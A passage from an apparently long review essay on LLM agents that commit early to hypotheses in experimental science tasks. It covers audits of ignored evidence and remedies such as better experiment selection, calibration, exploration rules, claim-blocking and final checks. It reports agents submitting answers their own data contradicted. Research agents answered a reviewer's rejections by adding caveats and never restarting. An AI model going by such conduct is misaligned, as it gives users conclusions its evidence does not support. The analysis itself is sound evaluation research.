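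The figures on ignored evidence come from only about 620 of these runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each run in overlapping windows of 20 messages and labeled the hypotheses, tests, evidence and judgments. It then drew arrows between them, for example from a result to the judgment it informed. A program searched the resulting diagrams for patterns and counted a run as ignoring evidence if any piece of evidence had no arrow leading out of it.

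By this method, agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of runs and left a hypothesis untested in 53%. They revised a hypothesis in response to contrary evidence in 26% of runs and never revised any hypothesis in 71%.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 requested a list of 20 molecules that matched a formula. The correct answer was on the list, but the agent guessed at structures one by one instead of using it. In another run, it proposed an isopropyl ester, simulated the spectrum, and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had one from three. It wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester," but then submitted the isopropyl ester, reasoning that simulations can be wrong. It had used only about ten model calls, although the tasks allowed at least 20.

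The 68% rate is a poor measure of how much harm ignored evidence does. The rate was 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best performer overall, and 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. It was also higher in procedural tasks (82%) than in hypothesis-driven ones (60%), even though the agents generally did better at the procedural ones. An agent that makes more observations has more chances to leave one unused, and many unused observations don't matter.

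The method probably also overcounts unused evidence. The annotating model had instructions to leave out any arrow it was unsure of, and because it worked in 20-message windows, it could miss evidence that was used much later in the run. Human experts agreed with 95.7% of the annotations in a sample of 25 runs, but they seem to have judged only the existing arrows without looking for missing ones.

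The 26% figure for revision has a different weakness, which is that it includes runs in which nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis. It is more useful to compare revisions with contradictions that the agent left unresolved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 41% of runs and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%. For GPT-4o the figures were 21% and 24%. In Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, co-author N. M. Anoop Krishnan says that even with clear contrary evidence AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan". That is too strong for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which revised more often than it failed to. (The exact rates deserve some caution, because a passage in the paper's appendix puts revision after refutation at just 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o.)

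The audit also has a category for premature commitment, which covers only runs where the agent committed to a hypothesis it hadn't tested at all. An agent that ran one weak test and then ignored a better one would not count. Only 5–11% of runs fell into this category, depending on the model.

An experiment in the same study avoids the problems of annotation. Ríos-García and colleagues took failed runs on tasks that agents normally solved between 20% and 80% of the time, removed the last step or two, and had an agent continue from there. On the spectra and ion tasks, these agents succeeded at most 12% of the time. They rarely recovered from wrong reasoning in the earlier steps, although those steps may also have left them without the data they needed.

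Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of them answering research questions. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those (about 60 runs) no agent acted on it. The errors typically entered less than a fifth of the way into the run, so the agents had plenty of time to notice them. But Claude annotated the runs knowing that all of them had failed, and contradictions are easier to see in hindsight.

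### Stopping too soon or failing to use evidence

Some failed runs lacked the evidence that would have exposed the error, as we would expect if agents fail mainly because they stop too soon. In 108 sessions the agent never tested the faulty part, and none of these sessions ended in a correct diagnosis. GPT-4o accounts for 43 of them, and it used only 28% of its budget on average. GPT-4.1 submitted a diagnosis without running any experiments in three sessions, and it was wrong each time. Stopping too soon also explains Gemini 2.5 Flash's first wrong formula in PhysGym, because nothing in its data contradicted the formula.

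Stopping experiments too early doesn't explain why so many agents submit answers that their own data contradict, as in CausaLab, or why agents tested a faulty signal and then blamed something else. It also doesn't explain why, within a given model, sessions with more experiments were no more successful. A failure to use evidence explains all three findings, and why a larger budget often helps so little.

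Results on LUCA's larger organisms also show that extra evidence can add little. The agents had to predict the effects of new interventions on healthy organisms. With 640 genes, DeepSeek V3.1 ran about 30 of roughly 740 permitted experiments and tested 16 genes, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 tested 526. DeepSeek scored 92% and Sonnet 93%, compared with about 67% for always predicting no change. But with 1,280 genes, Sonnet scored 98% and DeepSeek 82%, so broad testing may help in very large systems. Each score is an average over only ten organisms.

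Both problems may also come from poor predictions. An agent that can't work out what rival explanations predict will misread its results, and it will choose experiments almost at random because it can't tell which ones would separate the explanations. It will also have little reason to continue, since no further experiment looks likely to change its mind. The weaker agents in Kuroki and colleagues' study of catalysed reactions had the same difficulty with predictions.

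About 303 of the 420 diagnosis sessions ended in a wrong diagnosis, and these failures give a rough idea of how much each account can explain. In 36% of them, the agent never tested the faulty part, so the problem was in what it chose to test or when it stopped. In 15%, the agent tested the faulty part in both directions, so it seems to have failed to use the evidence it had. The other 49%, in which the agent tested the faulty part in only one direction, fit either account. Every model had budget left on average, so one more experiment might have exposed the fault, but the agent would have had to understand the result it already had to see that the experiment was worth running.

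## What reduces early commitment

Some remedies for early commitment change which experiments the agent runs, some change when it stops, and others make it check a conclusion before accepting it. The failures in LUCA suggest that extra experiments alone would not be enough, because many agents couldn't interpret the results they already had. Causal Discovery Bench allows a fairly direct comparison of remedies, since Liu and colleagues tried larger budgets, better tools and more guidance on the same kind of task.

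### More budget or better experiments

In Causal Discovery Bench, the agent must find an outcome's direct causes, ideally through controlled experiments, which change one variable and hold the others fixed. The main score, exact recovery, is the share of episodes in which the agent names every direct cause and nothing else.

Liu and colleagues first supplied Claude Sonnet 4.6 with experimental results for 15 tasks. It recovered the direct causes in 14 tasks when the results came from controlled experiments, and in nine when they came from uncontrolled ones. The model could mostly use good evidence, but it didn't compensate for evidence that was accurate yet misleading.

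They then tried four ways of helping agents that collect their own data:

| Change | Exact recovery | Controlled experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 125 times the budget | 17% → 78% | In no episodes → in 15% of episodes |
| Four basic statistical tools, smallest budget | Above 78% | Fewer than one per two episodes |
| Cap on the size of each purchase | 21% → 64% | In 22% → 73% of episodes |
| Written procedure, three models | 87%, 73% and 40% with the procedure | None → 2.7 to 4.5 per episode |

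The larger budget let agents test more variables, but they hardly ever held the other variables fixed when they did. Variables the agent had never tested accounted for 90% of errors at the smallest budget and none at the largest. Only 16 errors were left to classify there, and 81% of them concerned variables the agent had tested without holding the others fixed. Uncontrolled tests can still produce many right answers because they mislead mainly when one variable acts through another. In graphs without such indirect paths, they accounted for only 1% of errors.

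Lack of budget was not the main obstacle either. In a harder version of the task with nonlinear effects, a scripted solver recovered 82% of the parent sets (the sets of direct causes) with the smallest budget. The agents recovered 10% with that budget and 73% with a budget 125 times as large.

The statistical tools helped for a different reason. Observations use less of the budget than experiments in this benchmark, and every relevant variable is visible, so an agent can often find the direct causes by running a regression on observational data. Liu and colleagues attribute 94.4% of errors in the linear tasks to experimental design, but that figure does not account for the observations the agents had collected. The researchers ran the regression on those observations and found that in 65% of errors, the agent already had enough evidence to judge the variable correctly. Most of these agents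 therefore needed help using their data more than they needed new data, much like the agents in LUCA.

The cap limits how many individuals an agent can include in one experiment. For a test with an 80% chance of detecting the smallest effect, δ, against noise with variance σ², the benchmark uses the standard approximation

n = 16σ² / δ²

individuals in each group. With δ = 0.5 and σ² = 0.1, that is 6.4. An agent that buys hundreds for its first test wastes money it could use to test other variables. Recovery was highest with a cap of 7, when the formula called for 6.58. The cap works well partly because its designers knew the noise level and the smallest possible effect, which an agent in a real laboratory would have to estimate.

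The written procedure specifies which comparison the agent should make. With it, three models ran controlled experiments, which they had never done unprompted. Liu and colleagues conclude that instructions can supply the behavior but not the capability, because GPT-6 Astra scored 100% without any help. That seems too pessimistic, because two models besides GPT-6 Astra also ran controlled experiments unprompted, and they scored 60% and 53%, lower than two of the three models given the procedure.

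In the nonlinear version, the researchers also compared different kinds of instruction. One prompt explained the scoring and told agents to stop when another experiment was unlikely to change their answer. It did not improve their estimates of the effects, with a median error of 0.109 compared with 0.102 for the ordinary prompt. Another prompt set out a strategy: observe a sample, test each variable with the others held fixed, try at least four settings of each real cause, and use what is left where it reduces uncertainty most. With this prompt, the share of controlled experiments rose from 54% to 97% and the median error fell to 0.078. Advice about when to stop was much less useful than advice about what to test. (The prompts against confirmation bias in Wason's task also worked by suggesting particular tests.)

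### Experiments that separate rival hypotheses

Instead of advising the agent, a program can choose the experiments. Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-AutoSciLab*, describe a system that works like this:

1. A small language model proposes many hypotheses. The system groups them by form and keeps sampling until the mix of forms settles down.
2. A larger model selects a main hypothesis and some alternatives, and suggests where to look for differences between them.
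3. A program finds the experiment on which the hypotheses disagree most and runs it.
4. The system refits the hypotheses to all the data. It then refits the leading one to random resamples of the data to see whether its form and predictions stay the same.

If the leading hypothesis is stable, the system stops looking for experiments that separate it from its rivals and starts refining its constants. Otherwise, it goes back to testing the rivals. The system always uses its whole budget, so it can't stop early, but it can still commit early by moving to refinement too soon. The resampling in step 4 only partly guards against that. If all the data come from a narrow range of conditions, every resample will too, and a wrong law may look stable.

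With GPT-4o-mini as the larger model, the system found the right form of 67.6% of the laws in NewtonBench, compared with 6.5% for the same model working alone. PySR, a conventional equation-fitting program, found 24.1%, although its equations predicted the outcomes almost exactly in 74.5% of cases. Many of its wrong equations therefore fitted very well, as the wrong formulas in PhysGym did.

The gap between 6.5% and 67.6% overstates the effect of choosing better experiments, because the full system also has a memory, a second model and PySR to fit its equations. Kabra and colleagues got better evidence for the selection step by removing only the selection of experiments by disagreement, which substantially lowered performance on all three of their benchmarks. The best rival methods that chose their own experiments also needed about two to five times as many experiments as the full system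 to match its performance.

LLM-AutoSciLab's advantage was small on one benchmark of 57 simulated enzyme reactions. The system found the right form for 35% of them (about 20), compared with 32% (about 18) for Bayesian experimental design, which chooses informative experiments within a fixed class of models. On the easiest reactions, the Bayesian method did better, at 78% to 56%. A fixed list of hypotheses works well when it includes the true one. LLM-AutoSciLab is more useful when the list is incomplete, provided the language model proposes the right mechanism.

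A system can run good experiments and still rank its hypotheses badly. Murphy's correction to how this system ranked power laws improved its results without any new experiments.

### Giving the agent probabilities and costs

An agent could decide when to stop if it knew how likely it was to be right and how much it would lose by taking another step. Ding and colleagues call this approach Calibrate-Then-Act. In their box-opening game, Qwen3-8B followed the best policy in 23% of games when it didn't know the probabilities and 94% when it did. Without a thinking phase before acting, it followed the best policy in only 20% of games, even with the probabilities.

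For less artificial tasks, the researchers had to estimate the probabilities. In one task, Qwen3-8B could answer a factual question from memory or look it up first, but looking it up reduced the reward for a right answer. The model's stated confidence initially had a calibration error of 62 percentage points. The researchers fitted a correction by comparing stated confidence with actual success on other questions, which reduced the error to 3 points. With the corrected confidence in its prompt, the model earned an average reward of 0.293, up from 0.283.

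In another task, the agent had to write code to read a file whose format it didn't know. It could test parts of the format first or try the code immediately. Even after training with rewards that included penalties for these actions, the agent always ran a test first, including when the penalty for trying the code was small. When a small program gave it an estimate of the likely format based on the file's name, the trained agent adapted to the penalties. Its reward rose from 0.259 to 0.268, while its accuracy fell from 99.7% to 99.1%.

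These gains are small, and the second one comes from avoiding needless tests. The method aims to make the agent stop at the right point, which may be earlier than it otherwise would, so it doesn't make the agent more cautious in every case.

Neither task involves finding a hidden mechanism, but the correction could also help in tasks that do. Telling a model playing Eleusis how often the rules it was confident in had been wrong would give it good reason to test another card before guessing. The correction would require past problems with known answers, though, and one learned on easy problems could be wrong for hard ones.

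### A minimum period of exploration

A cruder remedy is to prevent the agent from finishing too soon. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* after agents in their pilot runs settled on an approach too quickly. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished machine-learning papers, along with $3,000 in model credits, computing power for experiments and six days. The agent could not start writing its paper during the first 48 hours unless a subagent, another copy of the model working under it, judged that the agent had explored enough.

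The rule did not work as intended. On the first question, about the personas of language models, the agent planned to explore for about 42 hours and evaluate three methods. It stopped exploring after five hours, when a quick test of the first method gave some positive results, and ignored the other two.

On the second question, about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data, the agent explored into the second day but still chose its main finding 40 hours earlier than planned. Within the first 14 hours, it had considered and rejected six approaches, mostly after tests on small or artificial datasets. It then argued that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist. This is also premature commitment, though to a negative conclusion. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called the inference "a huge leap".

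Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, a subagent that reviewed the drafts never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. The original authors rejected both papers.

The subagent could waive this rule, so a stricter one might have kept the agents exploring for longer. But the rule only controls when an agent may write, so it can't prevent the agent from settling on a conclusion before then. Even 48 hours of experiments would be poor evidence if they used too little data. The comparison with the pilots doesn't isolate the rule's effect, because the pilot agents also ran without a reasoning phase.

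Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and a loop that restarted the agent if it stopped with resources left. This agent spent all its credits in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. It had spent most of them trying out ideas before it began testing one on a larger scale, so its experiments were also too small. Budget use rose from less than half to all of it, but the evidence was hardly better. In the search games of *Failing to Explore*, by contrast, splitting a fixed budget between separate attempts helped, because each attempt started afresh.

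### Blocking a conclusion until there is more evidence

An agent can also make up its mind in small steps, by accepting a claim early and building its later plans on it. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPREWIND*, built a system to catch this in agents that research questions on the web and write reports. It keeps a graph of the agent's sources, claims, hypotheses and plans. Before the agent accepts a claim, GPT-4o predicts how the graph would change, and the system calculates a risk:

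risk = (narrowing + information loss + recovery cost) / 3 × (1 − coverage)

All the quantities run from 0 to 1. Narrowing is how far the claim would reduce uncertainty among the competing hypotheses. Information loss is the share of the evidence that contradicts the claim. Recovery cost measures how much later work would have to be redone if the claim were wrong. Coverage is the estimated chance that future research would expose the mistake.

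The system blocks a claim if the risk is above 0.35. Suppose the first three quantities are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, which average 0.6. If coverage is 0.5, the risk is 0.30 and the agent may accept the claim. If coverage is 0.2, the risk is 0.48 and the agent has to keep looking. This approach to early commitment is sensible because a tentative conclusion does little harm when the agent is about to test it.

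If strong contrary evidence turns up after the agent has accepted a claim, the system withdraws the claim and marks the plans and drafts that depend on it as out of date. It keeps findings that have independent support.

With GPT-4o as the agent, the share of accepted claims that later evidence overturned fell from 31.7% to 13.1%. Blocking accounted for nearly all of the drop. The share was 14.5% with blocking but no withdrawal, and 31.2% with withdrawal but no blocking. Withdrawal could hardly have lowered it, since it acts only after evidence has overturned a claim. On one of the two benchmarks, the share of findings in the reference answers that the agent's reports contained rose from 16.2% to 19.6% with GPT-4o, and from 36.5% to 40.3% with the stronger GPT-5.4.

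The drop in premature claims from 31.7% to 13.1% probably makes the system look better than it is. A claim counts as premature only if the agent later finds evidence against it, so delaying claims lowers the count by leaving less time for such evidence to appear. A claim accepted at the end cannot count as premature, however weak its support. The gains in the reports are more convincing, though Abaskohi and colleagues chose the best of a few settings, which may have favored their system slightly. They also didn't check GPT-4o's predictions directly.

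A research agent looks for published facts, and a model has to judge how reliable each source is and whether two passages conflict. In an experimental task, by contrast, the agent can create the evidence that would settle a question, and a program can compare a hypothesis with the measurements directly. Withdrawing a claim also helps less in an experimental task, because the agent can't get back the experiments it used to refine a wrong hypothesis.

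### A second look before submission

The last chance to catch a premature commitment is when the agent submits. CausaLab's verification step acts at this point, as does part of EpiCompass, Yu and colleagues' system for agents that run experiments.

EpiCompass keeps a tree of all the hypotheses in a run. A program replays each one on all the data and labels every result as supporting it, conflicting with it or neutral. The language model then assigns the hypotheses probabilities that sum to 1. To propose a new hypothesis, the system generates four candidates, and the model chooses one based on how well each fits the data and what it would add.

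During the run, the agent also receives short summaries that list results no hypothesis explains, inputs it has never varied or has tried at only two values, and pairs of hypotheses that no experiment has distinguished. A summary like this might have helped Gemini 2.5 Flash with the charge-density law in PhysGym.

When the agent first submits an answer, EpiCompass shows it the complete tree and the number of experiments it has left. The agent can revise its answer, run more experiments or submit the same answer again. EpiCompass doesn't reveal whether the answer is right, and the agent's next submission is final.

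Yu and colleagues compared EpiCompass with three other methods, using the same experiment budgets. ReAct is the plain loop of reasoning and acting. Like EpiCompass, Hypothesis Search generates four candidates and has the model choose one, but it doesn't use the tree. Popper runs experiments designed to refute the agent's hypothesis before submission and tells the agent whether the hypothesis passed. The table gives the percentage of tasks each method got right, which means finding an equivalent law in NewtonBench and predicting reaction rates closely in the enzyme tasks.

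| Task and model | ReAct | Hypothesis Search | Popper | EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewtonBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6 | 49.9 | 53.7 | 60.9 |
| NewtonBench, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7 | 40.3 | 44.2 | 53.0 |
| NewtonBench, Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5 | 67.0 | 66.5 | 72.1 |
| Enzymes, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 64.2 | 61.7 | 75.3 | 79.0 |
| Enzymes, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87.7 | 80.2 | 70.4 | 90.1 |
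| Enzymes, Muse-Glimmer-30B | 69.1 | 70.4 | 67.9 | 85.2 |

The NewtonBench gains are reliable because each figure comes from at least 648 runs. Each enzyme figure comes from 81 tasks, and the lead over the next-best method is only two or three tasks for the two Gemini models and 12 for Muse-Glimmer-30B.

Results were less impressive on a third benchmark, DiscoverPhysics, where agents work out the laws of invented worlds. EpiCompass cut the prediction error of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 25.5 to 1.4, but an agent that always predicted the average position would have an error of 1, so the model's laws were typically poor. Only one of its 33 runs met the benchmark's standard for success. Gemini 3.7 Flash had five successes with EpiCompass and two with ReAct, but its written explanations scored slightly lower with EpiCompass.

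#### What the second look contributes

Yu and colleagues tested which parts of EpiCompass mattered by removing them one after another, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the model. Removing the belief updates lowered the NewtonBench score from 60.9% to 57.7%. Removing the second look as well lowered it to 54.6%, and then removing the choice among four candidates lowered it to 47.8%.

The second look therefore adds about three points. With 972 runs in each condition, a difference of that size could be due to chance. The choice among candidates adds about seven points, which is less likely to be due to chance. Hypothesis Search generates just as many candidates but gained only about three points over ReAct, so seeing how each candidate fits the data before choosing seems to help more than having several to choose from.

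The researchers also classified the errors in 243 NewtonBench runs with each method. Agents kept their hypothesis despite recognizing a conflict with it in 38 runs with ReAct and 23 with EpiCompass. Runs with claims that the data didn't support fell from 61 to 48, while runs with too narrow a search fell only from 41 to 36. EpiCompass thus appears to improve the use of results more than the choice of experiments.

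EpiCompass also made runs longer, but not by much. On DiscoverPhysics, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average rose from 5.5 to 7.7 rounds of experiments, out of the 16 allowed. On the other two benchmarks, it averaged fewer than two rounds of proposing hypotheses even with EpiCompass, so many runs must still have ended with the first hypothesis the agent tried. That hypothesis may often have been right.

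### When checking does harm

A check can make an agent worse. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the plain agent solved 71 of the 81 enzyme tasks, and the agent with Popper solved 57. One possible reason is that temperature and acidity shift the measured rates by about 5%, and the law the agent has to find does not include these shifts. A test that ignored them would reject the right law and push the agent towards a wrong one. Yu and colleagues had EpiCompass tolerate errors of up to 6% in these tasks.

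Ordinary noise causes the same problem. Suppose each measurement has a 95% chance of falling within the tolerance when the hypothesis is right. The chance that all 20 measurements fall within it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. An agent that rejects its hypothesis after a single miss would therefore discard the right one about 64% of the time.

A check with no data behind it is riskier still. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes models that reviewed their own answers to reasoning problems and could then revise them. They corrected 10.8% of their wrong answers and spoiled 3.9% of their right ones. If a share a of the answers is right to begin with, the net gain is

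0.108 × (1 − a) − 0.039 × a,

which is positive only when a is below about 73%. At these rates, a review would lift an agent that is right 48% of the time, like GPT-5-mini in CausaLab, to about 52%. It would lower one that is right 94% of the time, like GPT-5.2-high, to about 91%. Replaying the measurements should do better than this because it gives the agent something outside its own reasoning to compare with, but strong agents still have less to gain from a check and more to lose.

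*Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that about 85–95% of the rechecks in models' reasoning only confirmed an earlier step. Checking can still be worthwhile if it takes little time and a mistake would be serious. Replaying a hypothesis on stored data takes almost no computing time, and DeepRewind's predictions added 14% to its agents' running time.

Extra experiments can be much more expensive than replaying existing data, and a rule that requires a minimum number makes an agent run them even when it has already found the answer. In a laboratory, it would make sense to replay the existing data first and run another experiment only if the replay shows a conflict with the agent's hypothesis or leaves two plausible hypotheses.
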